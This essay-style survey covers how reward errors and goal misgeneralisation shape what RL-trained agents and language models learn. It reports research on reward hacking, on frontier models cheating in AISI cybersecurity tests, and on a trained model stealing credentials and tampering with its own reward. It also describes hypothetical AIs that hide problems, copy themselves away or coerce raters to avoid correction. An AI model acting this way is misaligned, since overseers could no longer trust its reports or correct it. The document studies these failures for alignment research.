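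The proposal relies on people to correct the first reward if it is wrong. It also uses their satisfaction to revise the reward function, which seems wiser than adding it directly to the score, given what Ho and colleagues found. But the system still maximises whatever the network currently rewards. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes points out that an AI could raise a step count by strapping the user's tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise.

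This would be unlikely to satisfy the user, so the feedback should correct it. Byrnes agrees that correction works well at present. In what he calls "the usual agent debugging loop", developers train a system, see what it does, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. In the racing game Coast Runners, for example, a program learned to score points by spinning its boat in circles while on fire. A developer who sees this can add rewards for following the course.

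His objection is that the loop will stop working when an AI can plan around it. Just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, an AI that expects its developers to turn it off or retrain it if they notice a problem can hide the problem or copy itself somewhere else. If human feedback is part of the reward, the AI could also coerce the people who give it. *Reward Function Design* describes a hypothetical AI that kidnaps people's families to force them to give it good ratings.

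This would be a serious problem for the repertoire view, which relies on the trainer to notice and correct mistakes. It does not much affect the robot with the pink ball, which was not aware that it was being trained. The argument also applies only if the AI comes to want something its developers would object to, and does so before they have corrected it. Byrnes expects this to be the normal result for systems that learn mainly from experience, unless someone invents a reward function that makes them value kindness and following norms for their own sake.

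Byrnes makes an exception for today's language models. He thinks that kind behaviour from one of them is some evidence of how it will behave elsewhere, because it got most of its tendencies from human text. This is close to a repertoire argument, since the same imperfect feedback may be much safer for a learner that started by imitating people. Silver and Sutton's agents would start with less of that imitation. Nobody has built the kind of agent Byrnes is most worried about, so his prediction is still untested.

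### Models that grade themselves

Human feedback is slow and expensive, so researchers have also tried letting a language model produce its own rewards. In the simplest method, the model answers the same question many times, the most common answer is treated as correct, and every answer that matches it earns a reward. The feedback changes as the model does, but it contains no new information from outside the model.

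This can work surprisingly well at first. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the majority answer was right for only 37% of questions at the start of training, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. That is possible because wrong answers are often scattered. Suppose three of a model's ten answers agree on a wrong number, one is right, and the other six are all wrong in different ways. The three get a reward they should not have, and the right answer misses out, but the other six correctly get nothing. Training of this kind raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 questions of AIME, the American school competition. (Random rewards had also raised this model's score on those questions, though by less.)

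A gain in average accuracy can come from a model always giving its most common answer. Suppose that on 60 of 100 questions, the model's most common answer is correct, and it gives that answer half the time. On the other 40, its most common answer is wrong, and it answers correctly 20% of the time. Its average accuracy is 38%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 60%, but it never solves the other 40 questions. Gupta and Joshi report a similar pattern in one study of three models, which lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned only 0.7%, even though average accuracy stayed level or rose.

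In this example, accuracy would stop at 60%, but real training can end much worse. In one study using large sets of training questions, every kind of self-generated reward tested eventually led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 updates even in the most stable settings. In one run with majority voting, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 updates, while the model's own reward kept rising. In another study, accuracy dropped from 44% to 2.4% as the reward went up. This is probably because what a model learns on one question affects its answers to others. A model that gives the same stock answer to everything can earn full reward, since its answers always agree.

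Updating the grader along with the learner does not reliably prevent this. One group of researchers rewarded a model for being confident in its answers. When a frozen copy of the model measured confidence, the learner was exploiting that copy by about update 100. When the current model measured its own confidence, training stayed stable for 150 updates, but training with similar rewards collapsed in longer runs elsewhere. Other techniques for stabilising training have delayed collapse, but they can't correct an answer that the model consistently gets wrong.

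A modest amount of outside checking helps much more. One method accepts the majority answer only if a separate automatic system can restate it formally and prove it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Models trained this way did about as well as models trained with the correct answers, averaging 35.40 against 35.56 across nine tests in one case. Even an unreliable checker can help. In another method, a tool-based checker's approvals were right only 25% to 39% of the time, but giving extra weight to the answers it approved still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and test. Throwing out the answers it rejected made results worse.

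Correct answers for only some of the training problems can also be enough to prevent collapse, depending on which problems they cover. In one experiment, researchers obtained correct answers for 20% of the problems. This prevented collapse when they chose the problems that most needed checking, but not when they chose the same number at random.

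## Sorting reward errors that matter from those that do not

A trainer who can get correct answers for only a fifth of the problems needs to know which checker mistakes are worth removing. A checker makes a *false positive* when it rewards a wrong answer and a *false negative* when it fails to reward a right one. Anyone with the correct answers can count these mistakes, but the count is a poor guide to the damage they do. A checker that accepts half of all wrong answers at random may lower a model's accuracy by a few points, while one that accepts any answer containing a particular word can eliminate nearly all of it.

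### Random errors

Suppose a checker accepts a wrong answer with probability *p* and rejects a right one with probability *n*, and nothing else about the answer makes a difference. A right answer then earns 1 − *n* on average and a wrong one earns *p*. The gap between them, which would be 1 with a perfect checker, is

$$J = 1 - p - n$$

Random errors multiply every gap between an action's reward and the average by *J*, so if *J* is positive, the expected REINFORCE update gets smaller but keeps its direction. With *J* = 0.5, learning should take about twice as many updates. With *J* = 0, the rewards contain no information about which answers are right, and if *J* is negative, they favour wrong answers.

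*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule-based checker that rejects 12/36 because the answer key lists 1/3. Gupta and Joshi measured the error rates of two checkers on the MATH-500 problems.

| Checker | False positives | False negatives | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
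| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

If the judge's errors are random, the average update favours right answers even when the learner is still weak and most rewards go to wrong ones. Suppose only 10 of the learner's 100 answers are right. The judge rewards about 8 of those and about 30 of the 90 wrong ones, so nearly four out of five rewards go to wrong answers. The average update still favours right answers because each has an 84% chance of a reward, while a wrong answer has only a 34% chance.

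Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what random errors do under GRPO. If *b* is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, they find that in the simplest case it changes at the rate

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines whether wrong answers disappear or come to dominate. The last two factors make learning slow when the model is almost always wrong, and if it is never right, learning doesn't start. Rad and colleagues summarise the prediction for positive *J* as "rate, not fate", meaning that reward errors delay the model but do not change where it ends up.

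They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and randomly reversing some of the automatic test results. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| *J* | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
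| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Learning went in the predicted direction, but training stopped after 1,410 updates, so the table doesn't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this on school mathematics by giving two small Qwen models more attempts at each question. The gap persisted, though more attempts per question are not quite the same as longer training. Rad and colleagues' own theory also predicts a lasting gap if the developer adds a KL penalty, a common term that pulls the model back towards its starting policy. The model then settles where the reward and the penalty balance, so a weaker reward signal leaves it closer to that policy.

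In the two rows with *J* = 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. This may be partly because GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group, so a rare reward counts for more. For a model that is right 13% of the time and writes eight answers per question, the expected push towards right answers is about 25% larger when all the errors are false negatives than when they are all false positives. The expected difference disappears when the model is right half the time and reverses above that. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that neither kind of error was consistently worse. Rejecting 50% of right programs and accepting 5% of wrong ones gave a best score of 0.896, against 0.878 with the rates swapped. When the smaller rate was 15%, the order reversed, with scores of 0.860 and 0.886.

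### Why the same noise hurts one model more

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reversed the rewards for whole questions, so that every wrong answer to those questions earned a reward and every right answer earned nothing. Gupta and Joshi report that with 40% of questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% after training on correct rewards, even though *J* was only 0.2. With half of the questions reversed, the model failed to learn, as the formula predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, where *J* is 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning.

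Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a similar contrast and traced it to what the models had learned before. Qwen models tolerated many wrong answer keys in mathematics, while a Llama model's test results got worse once half the keys were wrong. Qwen had the same trouble with graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data, so the contrast is not only between two brands of model. Llama's training reward rose about as fast however many keys were wrong, which suggests that the model was memorising them.

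The researchers then found that a Llama model could learn from noisy rewards if they first trained it on worked solutions with explicit reasoning, but not if they first trained it on the final solutions alone. Extra pretraining on mathematics strengthened the effect but could not replace the worked reasoning. How much reward noise is tolerable therefore depends partly on what the model has already learned to do.

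The effect of reward errors also depends on how they are grouped. Gupta and Joshi report that in the programming experiments of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reversing the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups of answers lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing just 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. Easy questions are one likely reason. If all eight answers are right and the whole group loses its reward, the rewards are still equal, so GRPO makes no update. If each answer separately has a 10% chance of losing its reward, there is a 57% chance that at least one does, and GRPO then usually makes a right answer less likely.

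### Errors the learner can aim for

Random errors cannot teach a model to exploit them, because no feature of the answer makes them more likely. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with *systematic* ones, which depend on what the answer looks like. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where an exact checker is easy to write, and put one flaw at a time into the checker. Qwen3-1.7B-Base started at 20.6% accuracy and finished as follows:

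| Flaw in the checker | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Rejects right answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

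The last model learned the habit that went with the word "python", which was to write code that it could not run and make up the output. It could have just added the word to an otherwise correct solution. The "Certainly" model put its word at the start and then mostly did the sum correctly. Its accuracy stopped improving because almost every answer now earned the reward, so the algorithm had little to compare.

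The checker's initial error rate did not predict these results. Egashira and colleagues tested checkers that accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. These checkers made fewer mistakes at the start than one that accepted both, but training went worse, especially for a second model, OLMo3-7B. This was probably because the reward pushed answers in one direction.

Systematic false negatives did surprisingly little damage. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, so at first almost no right answer earned a reward. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo padded its answers with repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models learned to do the sums after a delay, although presumably no designer would have wanted either workaround.

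### Producing the trigger and being paid for it

To exploit a false positive, a learner must sometimes produce the trigger, or there is nothing to reinforce. Its answers with the trigger must also receive more reward than its other answers. An instruction-tuned Qwen model in the same study never wrote the word "python" during training, and the faulty checker did not harm it.

Egashira and colleagues also made the "python" flaw unreliable. When the word earned an undeserved reward 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit it and learned almost normally.

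A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the answers with made-up code are always wrong, so they earn a reward only when the flaw rewards them. At the start, ordinary working earns about 0.2 per attempt, so made-up code earns more even if the flaw rewards it only half the time. But ordinary working improves with practice. Once its accuracy passes 50%, it earns more than made-up code, and the algorithm starts to discourage made-up code. If the flaw rewards made-up code 80% of the time, the advantage lasts much longer, and if it always does, the advantage never disappears. The Qwen run at 80% did get worse for about 100 updates before it began to recover.

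To predict which flaws would do the most harm, Egashira and colleagues measured how good a model's answers were when they happened to contain a given phrase. They call this the phrase's *conditional advantage*:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

*S_t* is the set of answers that contain the phrase *t*. *A*\*(*y*) is how many standard deviations the true reward of answer *y* is above or below the average for the same question. A negative value means answers with the phrase are worse than usual. The researchers then trained OLMo once for each of many phrases, with a checker that accepted any answer containing that phrase. They give four examples.

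| Phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Rewarding "reason step by" led the model to repeat its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" also tended to appear in worse answers, but it was rarer and faded as the model learned to solve the problems. The first two phrases tended to appear alongside good working, so rewarding them slowed progress without ruining it. The measure is useful but rough, since the two phrases with negative values differed only about twofold in frequency, yet rewarding them produced final results 87 points apart.

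### When the answer key is wrong

The same reasoning applies to mistakes in an answer key. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separate wrong answers in the key that the model might give from those it never would. If the key wrongly lists 17 and the model never answers 17, none of its answers earns a reward and it learns nothing from the question. If it sometimes answers 17, training makes that mistake more common.

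The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems and averaged its scores over six mathematics tests. With 10% of the answer keys wrong, the model scored 44.5 if it could not produce the wrong answers in the keys and 38.2 if it could. With 90% wrong, the scores were 36.2 and 21.7. The untrained model scored 24.8, so training on 80 correct keys and 720 wrong ones still helped considerably when the model could not produce the wrong answers, but left it worse than before when it could. With 30% to 70% of keys wrong, the difference between the two conditions was less than two points. The test was harsh because the researchers kept taking new wrong answers from the model as it trained.

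*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that earlier claims about learning from bad data are invalid. According to Gupta and Joshi, 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answer keys in this work were correct when the researchers checked them. Using the model's own wrong answers as keys lowered its average score by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the data and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it. Gupta and Joshi think this conflicts less than it seems to with the 72.0% in Lv's experiment, because Lv's experiment reversed rewards at random instead of using the model's typical mistakes.

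### Flaws nobody planted

Researchers chose the flaws in most of these experiments, and the flaws in a checker in actual use may be harder to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi used MBPP, a standard set of short programming exercises whose tests let some wrong programs through. They report that these tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out problems. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 updates. The errors were specific to particular exercises, so probably no single habit would pass all the tests.

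A language model judge is more likely than fixed rules to have a weakness that a learner can exploit on every question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that replacing fixed rules with a model raised the share of right answers accepted from 84% to 92% on one set of problems. In training, however, learners found ways to get wrong answers past some of these more accurate checkers. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which 94% of a model's outputs turned into the same few empty words, because the judge tended to approve them. In a third study, five of ten training runs on a set of mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into blank answers.

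The problem also affects agents that move around simulated worlds. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied rewards from models that compare an agent's behaviour with a written instruction. If the instruction is to pick up a tool and then fix a machine, such a model may reward the agent for just picking up the tool. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents learned easy movements that earned these mistaken rewards, rather than the harder, well-timed actions the game required. Agents trained with the models' rewards often did worse than agents rewarded only for exploring.

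### The repertoire decides which flaws matter

A trainer can use a rougher reward when the learner has a large repertoire, but the learner also has more ways to exploit the reward's errors. The habit of writing Python shows both effects. Coin-flip rewards seemed to help Qwen2.5-Math-7B partly by making this habit more common. The same habit ruined a different Qwen model's performance on long decimal sums, because the model invented the program's output instead of doing the arithmetic. A trainer who knew only that the learner often wrote code could not have predicted whether rewarding the habit would help.

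Learners can also pick up a way to cheat before reinforcement learning starts. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers first trained six models on worked examples, 1.2% of which showed a way to cheat the checker. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 updates of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated even after seeing the examples. On the repertoire view, a trainer therefore has a reason to check whether the learner can nearly cheat, as well as whether it can nearly do the task.

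The budgerigar that pecked the wall instead of producing a new call is an example of this, because it already knew how to peck. A person listening for calls would probably have withheld the food, but the computer applied its rule exactly and fed the bird.

### How often AI agents cheat

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gave frontier models cybersecurity tasks with limits on allowed actions. It counted any attempt to reach the goal by a banned or out-of-scope action as cheating, and every model it tested for this cheated. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates across 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. Asking the models afterwards was not a reliable check, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time,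 although AISI allows that some of them may have misunderstood the rules.

We cannot tell from AISI's rates which rewards, if any, taught the models to cheat, but the rates matter to anyone about to train such an agent. An agent that cheated in only 1% of its attempts would still cheat about ten times in 1,000. If the checker accepts the result each time and honest attempts usually fail, reinforcement learning can reinforce the cheating. A faulty checker is therefore not safe just because the agent rarely cheats before training.

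### How far the evidence goes

Gupta and Joshi conclude that how much harm an error does depends less on how often it happens than on whether the learner can find and reproduce it. The controlled experiments support this well, but the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, most of the tasks were mathematical, and the models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. No study in the survey trained agents on long tasks with imperfect checkers, where cheating like that in AISI's tests would matter most. The formula for random errors has no established equivalent for errors that a learner can exploit.

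There is no general repair either. Cai and colleagues correct the updates for known error rates, as does *Noise-corrected GRPO*. This helps with random errors, but an error rate does not identify which answers the checker gets wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that one such correction failed on answer keys made from the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates.

### Looking for the flaw first

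A trainer can try to find exploitable errors before the learner does. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes an automatic search that tests a checker on many wrong answers. One faulty mathematics checker accepted 83% of them because it looked for the correct number anywhere in the text rather than in the final answer. A stricter version accepted none. The search deliberately chose difficult cases, so 83% is not the rate a normal learner would meet. A clean result rules out errors only on the kinds of answer the search tried.

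Another option is to use an exact checker, which takes more resources to run, for some of the training. Egashira and colleagues alternated one with their faulty checkers. When the flaw had only limited the model's progress, using the exact checker for one update in ten restored most of what was lost. With the "python" flaw, one in ten only delayed the collapse, and preventing it took an exact check on every second update. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct working, which satisfied both checkers.

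## Testing what was learned when the reward was correct

Even a correct reward function can score only the situations that come up in training. An agent can earn the maximum reward in those situations and still have learned a different rule from the one its trainer intended, and people may not notice until the situations change.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate this experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin and none for anything else. The game keeps generating new levels, so a program can't memorise a route, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the trained program generally ignored it and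 ran to the end of the level.

This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a program keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than what earned the reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the program must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little tuning would get it to do the task well. When they turned another program's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they count as an ordinary failure of skill.

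A program that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident, which makes the failure harder to measure. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that a program trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13% of the time. A baseline program got it 55.50% of the time, and the small difference may only mean that the trained program was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

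Langosco and colleagues also separately examined the part of their program that chooses actions and the part that estimates how much reward is coming. The estimate was highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. If the program's actions had been aimed at reaching the wall, it should have stopped there, but it ran through the wall all 114 times it got that far. So one training run with a correct reward had produced two different mistakes, with estimates that favoured the wall and actions that favoured moving right.

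### Why the reward cannot separate the two goals

If a programmer replaces "10 points for the coin" with "10 points for reaching the end of the level", the agent receives the same rewards at the same moments as long as the coin is always at the end. With the same random seed, training would produce exactly the same network, whichever rule the programmer meant.

The two goals come apart only if some training levels have the coin elsewhere. Let ε be the share of such levels, and *h* the chance that a program that ignores the coin hits it anyway. If both kinds of program always survive the level, the coin-seeker's advantage in average reward is

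$$10\,\varepsilon\,(1-h)$$

With ε = 0, the advantage is zero. With ε = 0.02 and *h* = 0.5, it is only 0.1 points out of 10, yet Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results.

When a reward fits more than one goal, the learner's biases determine which one it learns. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had mostly learned the colour rather than the shape. Garcia's rats showed a similar bias when they associated illness with a taste but not with a light that came at the same time. Langosco and colleagues expect a network to prefer goals that are simpler than the intended one or that give it more frequent feedback.

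The following examples have the same structure. The first two come from Langosco and colleagues and the others from Shah and colleagues.

| Task | In training | In the test | What the program did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find cheese in a maze | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Open chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |
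| Collect apples and avoid monsters | Games of 25 steps, with monsters nearly always around | Games of 200 steps | Kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone |
| Visit coloured spheres in the right order | A partner that knew the order | A partner that used a wrong order | Followed the partner and lost points |
| Evaluate expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3 | Ten examples, all with two unknowns | No unknowns | Asked questions such as "What's 6?" |

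The program with the spheres received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information needed to detect the problem, but it still did far worse than a program that moved at random. The last case involved no reinforcement learning. Gopher, a large language model, was only given ten examples in its prompt, so goal misgeneralisation isn't limited to systems trained with rewards.

Shah and colleagues point out that researchers designed many of these cases to go wrong. The cases show that an agent can fail to learn the intended behaviour even when the reward is correct, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens in ordinary training.

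### Would a reward that covers more situations help?

A defender of the specification view can reply that these rewards were correct only for a narrow set of situations, and that a reward covering more situations would have removed the problem.

Taken literally, this is wrong about CoinRun, because the reward function already gave 10 points for the coin wherever it was. Langosco and colleagues fixed the problem by changing the levels, not the function. The defender could fairly reply that a rule nobody ever applies doesn't specify much, and that choosing the training situations is part of specifying the task.

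On that broader reading, the evidence supports the reply quite well. Besides the 2% result, Shah and colleagues found that a program trained on games of 100 steps instead of 25 stopped collecting unnecessary shields, because it had practised with no monsters around. It behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

A little variation is not enough, though. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The program kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer in exactly the same place each time.

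A trainer also has to think of the right conditions to vary. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange a woman's social life, mostly by booking restaurants. Once the pandemic starts, it keeps booking restaurants although she would rather have video calls. Few designers in 2018 would have added a pandemic to the training data, and many other conditions always stay fixed throughout training.

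The program might do better if it could recognise an unfamiliar situation and ask for help. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun program call on a supervisor, and this consistently improved its results. But when the decision to ask depended on the program's internal state, the program asked only after it had made a mistake. The program could earn every reward in training without detecting the coin, and further investigation suggested that its internal state did not represent the coin at all.

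Training in more situations can help even if nobody scores them. *CoinRun* describes a second program that continued to learn on levels with moved coins, without receiving any reward information there. It learned to go for the coin, and turned back to get it in places where the standard program stayed stuck. The standard program had lacked experience that separated the two goals, and in this case that experience didn't have to come with a reward.

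### Correct answers with suspect reasoning

Language models usually write out some reasoning before they answer, and training can strengthen that reasoning along with the answer. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming exercises that each included one incorrect test. A solution could pass every test only by special-casing the incorrect one, which they counted as a hack. They told the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and it hacked 28% of the time. They removed the hacks, using a language model as a judge and checking many answers by hand, which left 146 solutions.

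Training the model on these solutions with the instruction still in the prompt made it hack less. Training it without the instruction made it hack significantly more than before, although the test exercises were of the same kind as the training ones.

The cause is probably in the model's reasoning. It mentioned the tests in half of the honest solutions, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one exercise, the model had to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered a workaround, then wrote the correct function. Training on this solution made the model more likely to write the correct function, but also more likely to consider a workaround unprompted.

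The models were trained to imitate selected answers rather than by reinforcement learning, though this resembles giving a reward of 1 to every honest answer and 0 to every hack. The result also depended on the model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked a lot to begin with, hacked less after training on the same solutions without the instruction. But every model hacked more after training without the instruction than after training with it. Azarbal and colleagues did not train on the code alone, without the reasoning, which would be the most direct test of their explanation. They say this effect is almost certainly not why today's frontier models hack.

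Turner sees the result as support for his view that a reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it. One reader objected that the reasoning was part of the text the model learned to produce, so the experiment doesn't show that training also strengthens hidden computations. This objection seems right. A defender of the specification view could add that the labels were perfect only for the final code. A reward could penalise suspicious reasoning too, but the model might then learn to stop writing such reasoning down while remaining just as likely to hack.

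### When learned cheating spreads

A reward can also affect behaviour in places where the trainer never applies it. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, summarise the misbehaviour as including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Unlike the coin reward, these rewards were faulty, but only about code, and nobody had rewarded sabotage.

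Attempts to reproduce this have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models at AISI on programming problems with three known loopholes, such as exiting before the tests could run. They used the prompt to tell some models about the loopholes. Others learned about them from about 70,000 made-up documents before reinforcement learning began.

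Most of the models learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour was uneven. Among the runs that learned to cheat after reading the documents, average misbehaviour ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%, and most of the increase came from one test, Frame Colleague. The worst of these models failed that test 65% of the time. However, a comparison model trained the same way but with the loopholes closed also drifted slightly towards misbehaviour, so it isn't clear how much of the worst result came from cheating.

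Yudelson and Ivanov used a much wider range of loopholes and gave the models no documents or hints about them. Both models learned to cheat, and one often wrote "let's cheat" first, but this training caused essentially no wider misbehaviour in either. Training the models to imitate bad examples did cause wider misbehaviour, so they were capable of it. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that reinforcement learning taught the models a collection of tricks. In one new maze task, for instance, a model could have found and exploited the file that calculated its reward, but it usually didn't look.

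A larger experiment at Anthropic produced worse behaviour. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, trained a model the size of Claude Opus in 80 environments that they knew it could cheat. In simulated security tests, the model stole passwords and other credentials and attacked another company's systems to get an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, which is part, but not all, of Turner's test for the kind of system he predicted ordinary training would not produce.

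Qi and colleagues' model appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader, or no way to earn a high reward by misbehaving. Yudelson and Ivanov's models likewise cheated most where they could easily guess what would earn a reward. These two experiments suggest that misbehaviour spreads more narrowly than Anthropic reported in 2025, and is concentrated on tasks where the model can pursue a score.

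### Changing the prompt and keeping the reward

Yudelson and Ivanov list three measures that Anthropic found effective in 2025: preventing the cheating, giving the model varied safety training, and *inoculation prompting*. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training to do the unwanted thing, or that doing it is acceptable, and leaving that instruction out afterwards. The model can earn the same rewards for cheating, but the cheating affects its other behaviour less.

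In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) show how this works in a simpler case. They trained GPT-4.1 to imitate maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally, the model would pick up both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and removed it for the test, the model answered in English, often in capitals. With an instruction about capitals instead, it learned to answer in Spanish without capitals.

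Their explanation is that the instruction makes Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general habits less. The REINFORCE update from the first section gives a rough idea of the effect's size. The push towards a rewarded action is proportional to 1 − π(*a*), where π(*a*) is the action's current probability. If the model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 95% of the time with it, the instruction reduces the push from 0.99 to 0.05 times the step size, making it about 20 times smaller. Azarbal and colleagues did the reverse when they removed an instruction that had made the hack-related reasoning unsurprising.

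The effect of a training prompt depends on its wording. Tan and colleagues trained models on code with hidden security flaws, which tends to make them behave badly in general. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts prevented much of the general bad behaviour, and so did a prompt saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors. A nearly identical prompt that didn't mention errors had no such effect. The protection was incomplete, because telling a model trained this way that it writes insecure code could still bring the general bad behaviour back during a test.

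Inoculation also depends on which behaviours the learner already has, because the prompt must be able to bring out the unwanted one. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to do this, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests. Earlier work found that prompts that bring out more of the unwanted behaviour inoculate better.

The evidence from reinforcement learning is less settled. Golechha and colleagues trained one model with six different prompts, some inviting it to cheat and some forbidding it. The model learned to cheat under all of them, and the prompts meant to inoculate it produced the most misbehaviour on two tests. The experiment used a training penalty that may have reduced misbehaviour overall, so the results are hard to interpret. Yudelson and Ivanov tried the opposite of inoculation, telling a model that cheating was completely unacceptable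 while still rewarding it for cheating. The model cheated less for a while and then resumed, but its wider behaviour didn't get worse, although under the theory it might have.

### What training selects, and what it leaves open

*The behavioral selection model*, the causal diagram of AI motives introduced earlier, helps explain why the same reward can have such different results. In this model, a motive gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes gets it selected. Its final strength also depends on everything else that makes the motive likely, such as pretraining or how simple it is, which the model calls a *prior*. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares this to updating a probability on evidence. If running right starts out nine times as likely as seeking the coin, and both always earn 10 points, the odds are still nine to one after training.

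Christiano argued that grading errors give seeking reward an advantage over doing the task. An exact reward would remove that advantage, but an agent could still earn just as much with motives other than the intended one. A coding agent might want reward itself, or it might have some long-term aim and behave well so that its developers deploy it. It might also have a set of narrow habits that happen to cover the training tasks.

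Inoculation helps the intended motive without changing the reward. If the prompt allows cheating, an agent that just follows instructions can earn full reward, so training no longer favours agents that ignore them. According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, the most important thing that model leaves out is that an AI's motives may also change when it reflects on them.

### Dogs that sit only in class

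Animal trainers face an everyday version of the same problem. A dog in class gets a biscuit each time it sits on the word "sit", and every biscuit is a correct reward, as every coin was. *Alignment Fine-Tuning*, the neuroscientist's account of training rats and mice, points out that the dog can't tell whether the important cue is the word, the park, the class, the owner or the biscuit in the owner's hand. The dog may then ignore the word at home.

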